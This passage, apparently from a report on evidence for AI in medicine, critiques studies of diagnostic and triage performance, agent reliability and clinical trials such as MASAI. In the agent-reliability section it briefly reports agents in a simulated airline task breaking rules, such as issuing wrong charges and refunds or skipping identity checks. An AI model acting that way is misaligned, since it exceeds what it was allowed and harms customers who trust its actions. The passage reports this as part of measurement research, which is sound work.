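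These results may understate what AI can do now, because developers have released much stronger models since o1 came out in December 2024. Even so, Brodeur and colleagues called the emergency experiment a proof of concept and said there was an "urgent need for prospective trials", in which researchers would follow patients from the time they arrive. They titled an earlier version of the paper *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), but dropped the word "superhuman" for *Science*.

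### Microsoft's simulated panel of doctors

Doctors usually have to decide what to ask and which tests to order before they have a complete record. Microsoft built a test of this skill from 304 of the *New England Journal*'s diagnostic puzzles and described it in a 2025 preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. A doctor or an AI starts with a few lines about the patient and must request everything else from a "gatekeeper", an AI that has the full case and reveals a finding only when asked. For example, they might learn only that a man of 50 has had a fever for three weeks. They could then ask about his travels, order a blood test, and either order a scan or give a diagnosis. Microsoft scores the accuracy of the final diagnosis and the estimated cost of the visits and tests.

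Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has a language model play a panel of several doctors who propose diagnoses, choose questions and tests, and challenge one another's conclusions.

In June 2025, King and Nori (2025) announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that Microsoft's MAI-DxO had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of cases, while 21 experienced physicians scored 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that Microsoft had restricted the physicians' access to textbooks, imaging resources and colleagues, which any doctor would rely on in a baffling case.

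The peer-reviewed paper of October 2026 partly answers this objection. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) gives accuracy on the journal cases as 83% for MAI-DxO, 36% for generalist doctors with reference materials and 22% for those without. MAI-DxO was therefore almost four times as accurate as doctors without references and just over twice as accurate as doctors with them. But the references closed less than a quarter of the percentage-point gap, so the ban on textbooks explains only a small part of the original result.

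The new paper also covers 325 emergency patients later admitted to a hospital, whose diagnoses ranged from common to rare. MAI-DxO diagnosed 80.3% of these cases correctly, and the doctors 46.8%. These scores cannot be compared with those of Brodeur's internists, because the internists could name five diagnoses and did not have to decide what information to request.

Most of the advantage seems to come from the language model rather than the panel. According to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, which relays a TechCrunch report, GPT-5 with a short, basic prompt scored 78.9% on the journal cases. The panel added about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost by about $3,000 per case, but brought no significant improvement on the emergency cases. It helped a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, much more, raising its accuracy from 46% to nearly 69%. One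 possible reason for the small gain with GPT-5 is that all the simulated doctors run on the same model and so may overlook the same illness, much as Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes.

### Questions to ask of a superiority claim

What such results mean for an emergency depends on whether the researchers scored critical cases separately and whether they counted harmful errors. It also depends on whether the AI gathered the information itself or was given it, and whether the doctors worked under realistic conditions.

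In one experiment with 18 teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues separately scored how well o1-preview and doctors identified dangerous illnesses. Earlier researchers had listed each case's "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which a doctor must consider even if they are unlikely because overlooking them could be disastrous. Given only the triage information, o1-preview included a median of 92% of these diagnoses, but in about a quarter of the cases it left out 38% or more. It did not do significantly better than fully trained doctors or trainees, though 18 cases may have been too few to reveal a real advantage. Yet graders gave its written reasoning full marks on 78 of 80 responses from the same set of cases, compared with 28 of 80 for the fully trained doctors. A reader who saw only those marks would expect a large advantage on dangerous illnesses too, which the experiment did not show.

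A system can have high overall accuracy and still miss critical cases, as the earlier example of the machine and the doctor with 20 critical patients showed. MAI-DxO was wrong on about 64 of the 325 emergency patients. If 30 of the patients were critical cases, it could have missed all of them and still scored 80.3%. That is very unlikely, because a system that leads by 33 points overall probably leads on many critical cases as well. But overall accuracy does not show whether the system is weak at diagnosing one dangerous illness, such as a torn aorta that looks like a heart attack.

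Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, give some reason to look for such weaknesses. They tested 21 language models on 29 vignettes, and the models consistently did worst at *differential diagnosis*, which means listing the illnesses that could explain the symptoms. The models did better at naming the final diagnosis and managing the patient. This does not contradict Brodeur's results, since an AI can be worse at this task than at others and still be better at it than doctors. But doctors use this list to decide which dangerous illnesses to rule out.

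The comparisons left out some of the patients for whom a mistake would be most serious. Brodeur's team chose patients at random from those admitted to general medicine or medical intensive care, and Microsoft's emergency cases were also admissions. Someone with a heart attack whom a doctor had wrongly sent home could therefore not appear in either set unless the hospital admitted that person on a later visit. Neither experiment can measure how often an AI would send such a patient home or keep a healthy person in hospital. However, researchers have tested ChatGPT Health, a chatbot for the public, on its advice about how urgently people need care.

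Counting correct diagnoses also does not measure harm. In Brodeur's emergency experiment, a list of diagnoses that put a heart attack first and a torn aorta fifth would have counted as correct for a patient with a torn aorta. But a doctor who acted on the first diagnosis might have given a drug that stops blood from clotting, which could kill the patient.

Microsoft's measure of cost has a similar limitation. Suppose 100 patients with chest pain could each have a $500 scan, and only one has a torn aorta. A system that scanned nobody would save $50,000 and lose one percentage point of accuracy. It would score well on both cost and accuracy, even though one patient might die.

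Neither AI had to examine a patient or hold a conversation with one. According to the earlier version of Brodeur's paper, o1 received the nurse's notes, the patient's vital signs and a presumptive diagnosis at triage. Later it had the emergency doctor's account of the illness, the examination findings, the test results and the doctor's reasoning about them. By admission, it also had the admitting doctor's assessment and plan. o1 was thus partly interpreting information that doctors had already selected because they thought it mattered. This objection is weakest at triage, when o1 had no doctor's reasoning to draw on and its lead was largest.

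MAI-DxO had to decide what to ask, which is an important part of a doctor's work. But the gatekeeper answered its questions from a written case, whereas a frightened patient may forget a symptom, misunderstand the question or be too embarrassed to mention a drug. An AI can therefore ask the right question and still get a wrong answer, and neither experiment measured how well it would notice such errors.

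The doctors' working conditions were unrealistic too, sometimes in ways that favoured the AI. Brodeur's internists were not emergency specialists, and they could not see or question the patients. That is normal when a colleague gives a second opinion over the telephone, but an emergency doctor can see that a patient is grey and sweating. The *New England Journal*'s puzzles would normally go to specialists or a team, but according to UA.News, Microsoft's comparison included neither.

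The choice of puzzles also puts doctors at a disadvantage, because the journal publishes cases that are instructive because doctors find them hard. If two students each get 80% of questions right but make different mistakes, a test built from questions the first student once got wrong will make the second look much better. Microsoft's doctors had not themselves failed on the journal's cases, but doctors tend to find the same cases hard. The emergency patients are better evidence in this respect, because nobody chose them for being puzzling, and MAI-DxO still had a large lead.

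### The argument for leaving doctors out

In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion essay whose authors include the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla. It lists five tasks on which AI already "rivals or outperforms" doctors: getting medical information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. Emanuel and his co-authors expect the gap to widen because AI is improving while doctors who rely on it may lose their skills.

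They go further and argue that a doctor who supervises a better AI is likely to make its results worse. They cite evidence from medicine and other fields that once AI consistently outperforms people, it also does better alone than when working with them. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, quotes their conclusion that superior autonomous AI will "likely be ready" for some medical work by 2030.

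Some evidence supports the claim about supervision. Vaccaro found the same pattern on average across 106 experiments, and the Swedish doctors who looked at eardrums did worse with an AI's help than the AI would have done alone. But a doctor can lower an AI's average accuracy and still prevent harm. Suppose an AI makes 60 errors in 1,000 patients, ten of them in critical cases. A supervising doctor corrects five critical errors and five routine ones, but wrongly overrules the AI on 30 routine patients. Accuracy falls from 94% to 92%, but critical errors fall from ten to five. Because routine errors rise by 25, supervision is worthwhile only if a critical error is more than five times as bad as a routine one.

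However, if the 30 included more than five critical cases in which the doctor wrongly overruled the AI, the doctor would increase both the total number of errors and the number of critical ones. Comparing average scores can't show which of these possibilities is correct, so the essay's general claim about human supervision goes beyond its evidence.

The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, disputed the essay. According to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese report based on a *Wired* article, the association's chief executive, John Whyte, objected that some of the studies cited were simulations rather than blinded experiments. He also said that some contradicted the essay, such as a February study in which most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. He told Owens that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising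 medicine, which he called "an art".

Whyte's point about blinding does not apply to Brodeur's emergency experiment, where the graders could rarely tell which lists came from the AI. His example is a stronger objection, because getting information from patients is the first of the essay's five tasks. A chatbot may reason well about a complete set of symptoms and still fail a patient who does not know which ones to mention. Calling medicine an art is not an argument about accuracy, but Whyte also asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency department. That is a fair question for someone who relies on average scores, though it does not show that a doctor would do better.

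The essay also relied on some weak comparisons. Medical Economics reports that the essay's evidence included an "AI diagnostic orchestrator". If this was Microsoft's system, the only results available in August came from the preprint, in which the doctors had no textbooks. The physician Vinay Prasad called the essay "foundationally weak, even as an opinion piece" and complained that it depended heavily on a study with six vignettes. He saw little value in publishing predictions that AI might take over much of a doctor's work, though he did not object to the idea itself.

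Both sides have an interest in the outcome, which is a reason to look at the studies themselves rather than at who cites them. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* quotes a comment that two of the essay's authors "stand to gain directly" from the future they recommend. The AMA's members could lose work.

The studies give good evidence that a language model can name the right illness more often than a generalist doctor when both work from the same written information. Such a model could already be useful for second opinions, particularly where no specialist is available. But no patient in these experiments received treatment based on the AI's advice, so the experiments cannot show whether patients would be safer if the AI replaced the doctor or if a doctor followed its advice.

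Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess with patients who agree to talk to it alongside their normal care. UA.News reports that researchers will compare its recommendations with doctors' decisions. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) adds that the researchers will test how well it triages people in the waiting room. These tests would show whether the system can get the information it needs from real patients.

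Measuring the AI's performance in critical cases would take a much larger study. Suppose doctors miss 5% of critical cases and the AI misses 2.5%. A randomized trial comparing them would need about 900 critical cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one patient in 50 is a critical case, each group would need about 45,000 patients.

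## Tests of AI systems on emergencies, repeated runs and reworded inputs

People whose symptoms are getting worse at home may ask a chatbot whether to go to hospital. The comparisons with doctors described above could not test that advice, because their emergency patients had already reached a hospital. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for health questions designed partly to advise users how urgently to see a doctor. Researchers in New York began testing it two days later.

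### The ChatGPT Health test

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 patient scenarios in two versions each, one with only the patient's symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They then made 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes by changing the patient's race and sex, adding or leaving out another person's opinion of the symptoms, and adding or leaving out an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of insurance. ChatGPT Health had to answer each of the 960 variants by choosing one of four levels of urgency.

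Three physicians decided which answers were right. Half of the vignettes had one right answer, and the other half had two neighbouring ones. The table gives the results for the vignettes with one right answer.

| Right answer | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
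| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The 52% in the bottom row became the study's best-known result. It represents 33 of 64 responses to four vignettes about just two patients. One was a 36-year-old with asthma who was still wheezing after using his inhaler four times. The other was a 23-year-old diabetic with early *ketoacidosis*, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. According to the supplement to Ramaswamy's paper, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma patient in 28 of 32 responses and the diabetic in five of 32. Testing only the asthma patient would have given a rate of 88%, and testing only the diabetic would have given 16%.

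In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health's explanations mentioned a raised level of carbon dioxide, an early sign that breathing is failing, but then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the chatbot got textbook emergencies right but had trouble when there was an "element of time". During peer review, the team added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses to these cases.

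Counting all six emergencies together lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). The researchers chose the illnesses, and real patients would have a different mix, so neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general.

A reviewer objected in the paper's published peer review file that the model was not really "being stress tested 960 times" if most of the variations made no difference to its answers. The same objection applies to the 128 successes. If they were independent, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 2%. But if ChatGPT Health nearly always gives the same answer to variants of one illness, the evidence is closer to four successes in four illnesses, which is compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%.

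### A friend's opinion and a missing banner

In half of the variants, the patient reported someone else's view of the symptoms, which was either false reassurance ("My friend said it's nothing serious") or false alarm. Among the vignettes with two acceptable answers, ChatGPT Health's recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% of those without. The paper's abstract describes this as the effect of family or friends playing down the symptoms, and says that most shifts were towards less urgent care, though only 21 of the 40 were. Of the 32 shifts with a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable.

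In the urgent and emergency vignettes with a single right answer, under-triage was slightly less common with a relative's reassuring remark (13.4%) than without one (17.9%), though the difference may be due to chance. The test therefore provides little evidence that such a remark would stop ChatGPT Health from sending someone to hospital, although a later experiment with a different model provides more.

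The researchers found no significant effect of race or sex, but the test was too small to rule out an important one. For example, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the diabetic patient with test results in one of eight variants when the patient was white and in four of eight when the patient was Black. That gap could easily arise by chance in 16 responses.

ChatGPT Health's suicide alerts, which are banners linking to an American crisis line, were more clearly erratic. The banner appeared in all 16 responses to a 27-year-old man who said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none of 16 when his message also included normal blood test results, which had no bearing on his risk. ChatGPT Health advised him every time to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians had accepted as reasonable.

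Ramaswamy's team then tested more patients with suicidal thoughts, for a total of 14 vignettes and 224 responses. The banner appeared in 41 responses, all to the same four vignettes. The team calls the pattern inverted, because the banner was less reliable for patients who had thought of a method than for those who had not. According to the supplement, it appeared in 16 of 96 responses for patients who had thought of a method and in 23 of 96 for patients who had active suicidal thoughts but no method. Each of these totals comes entirely from one scenario, so a different choice of patients might have reversed the order. The case of the man with the blood tests is better evidence of a fault, because the patient was the same both times.

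### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, OpenAI argued that it built the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it at the time while work on its safety continued. NDTV quotes the company as saying that it continuously updates the model.

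The test was unlike a conversation because its instructions told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, to answer with a single letter, and to choose one even if it would normally ask a question. Ramaswamy's team argued that this made the test easier, because real patients leave out symptoms that a vignette includes. But patients can supply missing symptoms when asked, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

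### The same cases in other formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format mattered. They gave the 60 vignettes to six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could not include ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia, where they work. They used only the plain variant of each vignette, in which the patient was a white man who mentioned no outside opinion or obstacle to care.

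The researchers presented each case in its original wording and again with the same facts reworded to sound like a patient. They asked for either a letter or an ordinary written answer. Two language models then converted the written answers into letters.

| Wording | Form of answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
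| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

Free text in a patient's words gave the worst results, both overall and in emergencies. It should have given the best results if the artificial format had caused the failures.

But the written answers were often better than their scores. When the diabetic patient had no test results, the models typically advised him to check his blood sugar and ketones at once, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he could not take them. The two language models that scored the answers were told to consider only the main recommendation, so they often recorded this advice as "within 24–48 hours". When the same message asked for a letter, all 12 answers were "emergency department now". Every emergency that the models under-triaged in free text received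 the 24–48-hour grade rather than a lower one.

About 60% of all free-text answers to the rewritten messages gave advice that depended on something the patient had not yet checked or reported. The test ended before the patient could reply, so it measured only the start of a conversation. OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT Health does better when it can ask questions therefore remains unresolved. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend testing it with scripted patient replies.

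The answer format can matter far more in a single case than these averages suggest. In an earlier experiment, the team used an asthma vignette that language models had written under a physician's direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in none of 25 letter answers, so its failure rate on this case was 0% or 100% depending on the format. Switching from free text to letters reduced the number of correct answers from 25 to four for GPT-5.2 and from 25 to six for Gemini 3 Flash, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

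The first version of the paper contained only this earlier experiment, in which more natural messages raised accuracy by 6.4 points across 17 scenarios. In its title, the researchers attributed the failures to the format, "not model capability". After the models did worse with free text on the original 60 vignettes, the researchers changed this to "not only model capability" and withdrew the general claim that natural conversation corrects the models' failures.

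Changing the instructions can substantially raise or lower a model's accuracy. In a single run, the researchers told the models to reason like an experienced clinician and to separate how serious a condition was from how soon the patient needed care. GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy on the rewritten vignettes rose from 74% to 90%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 81% to 67%. A company would have to retest an instruction that helped one model before using it with another.

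### How much of the original finding survives

Fraile Navarro's team points out that ChatGPT Health under-triaged only one of the four emergency vignettes in their plain variants, or 25%, compared with 52% across all variants. The lower figure is no more reliable than the higher one, and it makes the chatbot look better than it was. On the asthma vignette without test results, the chatbot recommended the emergency department in only one of 16 variants, which happened to be the plain one. With one variant of each vignette picked at random, it would under-triage about two of the four on average (33/16).

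The asthma result itself is repeatable. In the version with only symptoms, the six newer models also mostly recommended less than immediate emergency care. They sent the patient to the emergency department in four of 12 runs with the original format and in none of 12 with free text in a patient's words. Physicians disagree about whether this is a mistake. Ramaswamy's three physicians, who relied on published guidelines and agreed closely with one another, considered it one, but the physician who reviewed answers for the replication did not think the patient necessarily had to go to an emergency department. If that physician is right, most of the 52% was not error.

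That would leave the diabetic patient with test results, whom ChatGPT Health under-triaged in five of 16 responses. This failure is harder to excuse because ChatGPT Health correctly named ketoacidosis, an emergency by definition, in its explanations and still recommended waiting. The newer models recommended the emergency department for this patient in all 42 runs, whatever the format. ChatGPT Health ran on a small model, GPT-5 mini, which may explain the difference.

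The replication also strengthened one of the weaker findings. Fraile Navarro's team ran the 16 variants of the vignette about the diabetic patient without test results on two models. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in all eight variants that left out another person's opinion, but in only one of the eight that included it. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16. A casual remark can therefore sway some models in a real emergency, even though ChatGPT Health was right in every variant of this vignette.

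No one could check the suicide alerts this way, because the banner is part of the ChatGPT Health product, not the underlying models. That finding still holds for the January 2026 version. OpenAI has since announced a feature called Health in ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026). People may therefore now be using something different.

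Later models still under-triage some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on questions about breathing problems and collected 150 responses from each, including 50 to high-risk cases. In the high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. The published counts imply rates of 3%, 6% and 9% in each model's other 100 responses. Part of this gap is unavoidable because a patient who should stay at home can't be under-triaged.

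### Psychiatric emergencies

Four emergency vignettes are too few to estimate a failure rate. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 28 emergency vignettes and 84 less urgent ones. GPT-5.4 wrote the vignettes from a plan by two psychiatrists, one of whom checked them all. In March 2026, the team tested 15 chatbots from eight companies, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. For each vignette, the chatbot received one message with all the relevant facts and chose one of four levels of urgency.

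The chatbots under-triaged emergencies in 23 of 415 responses (5.5%). The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because the responses cover only 28 cases. When the team instead used the cases that at least three-quarters of a separate group of clinicians had called emergencies, the rate was 8.1%.

This is much lower than 52%, but the tests differ in too many ways to show that psychiatric emergencies are easier. The models were different, the messages were long and complete, and the instructions identified the task as psychiatric triage.

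Of the chatbots' 786 mistakes, 763 were recommendations that were too urgent. When a patient needed an assessment within a week, the chatbots chose that level only about 20% of the time. A chatbot that called every case an emergency would never under-triage anyone, so a low under-triage rate means little without the number of false alarms. People who repeatedly get urgent advice for minor problems may stop following it, as drivers and pilots stop responding to alarms that are mostly false.

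Some of these mistakes may reflect disagreement about the right answer. When two clinicians rated the same case, they chose the same level only 63% of the time.

In the 23 misses, the chatbots' explanations resembled those in the asthma case. The chatbots often described a severe decline or a patient who could no longer keep themselves safe, then recommended care within 24 to 48 hours because a classic emergency sign, such as an active intention to commit suicide, was absent. Both tests suggest that a chatbot can list the right danger signs and still draw the wrong conclusion when the most familiar sign is missing.

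The chatbots gave a high confidence rating all 23 times they missed an emergency, so the ratings were of no use for deciding which answers to check. This does not mean that the chatbots were especially confident when they missed an emergency, because 95.6% of all their ratings were high. Even if confidence had nothing to do with accuracy, there would be more than a one in three chance that all 23 misses had high ratings.

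### Running the same task again

The triage tests varied the patient's details or the format of the question. An AI system can also give different results when it is given the same input again. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured this in AI agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which they presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

One study tested 15 models as agents, from GPT-4 Turbo, released in 2024, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which require browsing the web and handling files. They also attempted tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent deals with simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. Each agent tried every task five times.

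To measure consistency, the researchers work out the share of runs *p* in which the agent succeeds at a given task, and then average

(2*p* − 1)²

over all the tasks. A task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and a task on which it succeeds half the time contributes 0.

A test that runs each task once would give the same score to two agents that both succeed in 90% of runs, even if one is less consistent than the other. If the first agent fails at random in 10% of runs on every task, its *p* is always 0.9. Its consistency is therefore (1.8 − 1)², or 0.64, and its chance of completing a given task five times in a row is 59% (0.9⁵). If the second agent always fails the same 10% of tasks and always completes the rest, its consistency is 1, and it completes 90% of the tasks five times in a row.

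The second agent is easier to work with because its users can learn which tasks to do themselves. But a consistency of 1 does not guarantee safety, since even an agent that failed every task would score 1. If the tasks the second agent always fails are the critical ones, it will be useless in an emergency.

Repetition can help only the first agent. Running it three times and taking the majority answer lowers its failure rate from 10% to 2.8%. The second agent still fails 10% of tasks because it fails the same ones on every run. Neither agent can safely repeat an action that takes effect immediately, such as sending a refund.

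Five runs give only a rough estimate of *p*, which on average makes an agent look more consistent than it is. The agent that fails at random would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64.

ChatGPT Health was right in 11 of 16 variants of the case of the diabetic patient with test results, which gives a consistency of only 0.14 by the same formula. Some of that variation may come from the changes of wording and some from chance. The researchers sent each variant only once, so they cannot separate the two.

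### What improved and what did not

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents had become much more accurate over about 24 months but only slightly more reliable overall. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Consistency remained low even in the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to approach a task.

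Rewording the instructions also caused failures. The team wrote five paraphrases of each task and compared the agents' accuracy on these and on the original wording. Most agents handled tool errors and changes in database format well, but some did noticeably worse when only the wording of the request changed. The newest models were modestly better at handling rewording.

This measure may miss some of the problem because it compares only total accuracy. If an agent solved half of the tasks in their original wording and only the other half when they were paraphrased, it would get a perfect robustness score even though the outcome of every task had changed.

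*Calibration*, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its success rate, improved noticeably. But an agent can be perfectly calibrated without helping its user decide which answers to check, for example if it succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one. Agents must also be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. On that measure, recent models had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest had become worse.

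The newest models also broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity before changing a booking. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation, and severe violations were rare. The researchers kept these results out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%.

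These benchmarks differ greatly from work in an emergency department. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. With five runs of each task, an agent produces 130 results. Even if none contained a severe violation, the true rate could be as high as about 2%, or higher because repeated runs of one task are not independent. A language model judged the violations and may have made mistakes. The team also tested the agents with only one set of tools and instructions for each benchmark, and other setups might have made them more or less consistent.

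### Long tasks at 50% and 80% success

The more reliable an AI agent has to be, the shorter the tasks it can handle. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. For 80% success, the tasks had to be only about 15 minutes long. Newer models can do much longer tasks.

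That fourfold gap fits a rule in which halving a task's length doubles the odds of success. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so the task has to be a quarter as long as one with even odds. If the rule held up to 99% success, or odds of 99 to one, the same model would be that reliable only on tasks of about 36 seconds or less.

The 36-second figure is an extrapolation, and the rule behind it may not hold so far from the data. At 99% success, a few badly written tasks could also account for most of the apparent failures. METR's tasks come mainly from software and related work, and a computer can usually check the answers, which is rarely true of a diagnosis. Estimates for the best models are also very uncertain, because few of the tasks are long enough to make those models fail.

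The 80% figure also doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. The agent might fail one run in five on every 15-minute task, or always fail the same fifth of those tasks.

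## Trials in clinics and with the public

An AI system can give good answers in a test and still do little for patients, because doctors may ignore it and patients may leave out the symptom that matters. A *randomised trial* measures what happens when people use the system. Researchers decide by chance who gets it and who gets the usual alternative, then compare the two groups. Suppose an app reminds people to take their pills and is never late, but half of its users mute it within a week. A test of the app's timing would find nothing wrong. If researchers gave the app to a random half of a clinic's patients and counted missed doses in both halves, the results would include the effect of the muting.

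The earlier formula for a human check requires an estimate of how many of the machine's errors the person catches. A trial does not need this estimate because any error the person misses counts against the system in the results. But a trial often cannot show why a system helped or failed to help.

Few trials have tested language models in clinics or with the public. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) identified 4,609 peer-reviewed clinical studies of these models from January 2022 to September 2025, of which only 19 were prospective randomised trials with real patient data. The best evidence on medical AI in use comes from an older, narrower kind of system that reads mammograms.

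### Breast screening in Sweden

In standard screening in Sweden, two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could make the second reading unnecessary for most women. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or to screening with AI. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

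The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. They are a good measure of missed cancers because doctors find them regardless of how the radiologist or the software assessed the mammogram, although some grow only after the screening. The final results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026).

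| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Larger interval cancers (over 2 cm or more advanced) | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would be acceptable if its rate of interval cancers was no more than 20% above the standard rate. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported screening narrowly met this criterion. If the true rate were 18% higher, there would be one extra interval cancer for about every 3,200 women.

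ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presented the 12% as an established reduction. But the rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, and a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. The same is true of the differences in invasive and larger cancers.

The evidence that AI helped radiologists find more cancers is stronger. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. But the group screened with AI had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the 76 extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some of these women may have benefited from earlier treatment, while others may have been treated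 for a cancer that would never have harmed them.

Even so, MASAI is strong evidence that this system is dependable. The women were an ordinary screening population, nobody picked the cases for their difficulty, and the trial counted missed cancers for two years. The radiologists were doing their normal work, with the pressures and habits that laboratory experiments leave out. In Taib's small experiment, when readers could see the AI's prompts, they found far fewer of the cancers it missed. The same may have happened in MASAI, but if so, the AI's benefits at least roughly made up for it.

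The task was also unusually suitable for a machine. The software answered one question about one kind of image, and it could not clear anyone by itself. If it gave a low score to a woman with cancer, one radiologist still read her mammogram, instead of two. Lund University reports that the radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, as expected if about one mammogram in eight still went to two readers. The trial does not show what would happen if a hospital removed the last reader. It also tested only one product, Transpara version 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*).

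### Certified software for difficult diagnoses

Language models give doctors advice on a much wider range of problems. Prof. Valmed, a language model built for medicine, has since March 2025 carried the CE mark that allows its sale for medical use in the European Union. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes ALLIANCE, a randomised trial of the software with 82 physicians at seven institutions in Germany and Norway. Johannes Knitza and colleagues released the results as a preprint, which has not yet been peer reviewed.

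Each physician diagnosed three patients from published case reports. One was a 61-year-old man with Cogan syndrome, a rare disease, who had ringing in his ears, worsening hearing, painful joints, blurred vision and red eyes. The physicians named up to three possible diagnoses and said how confident they were. Half of the physicians could then consult Prof. Valmed. The others could use any resource except a language model, according to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah.

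Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the accuracy of the physicians' first choices before and after they looked for help.

| | Before | After | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prof. Valmed | 22.2% | 33.3% | 94 seconds |
| Usual resources | 23.3% | 35.0% | 206 seconds |

The two groups improved by almost the same amount, but the physicians using Prof. Valmed took less than half as long. They also more often included the right diagnosis among their three suggestions (49.2% against 39.2%), though that difference could be due to chance.

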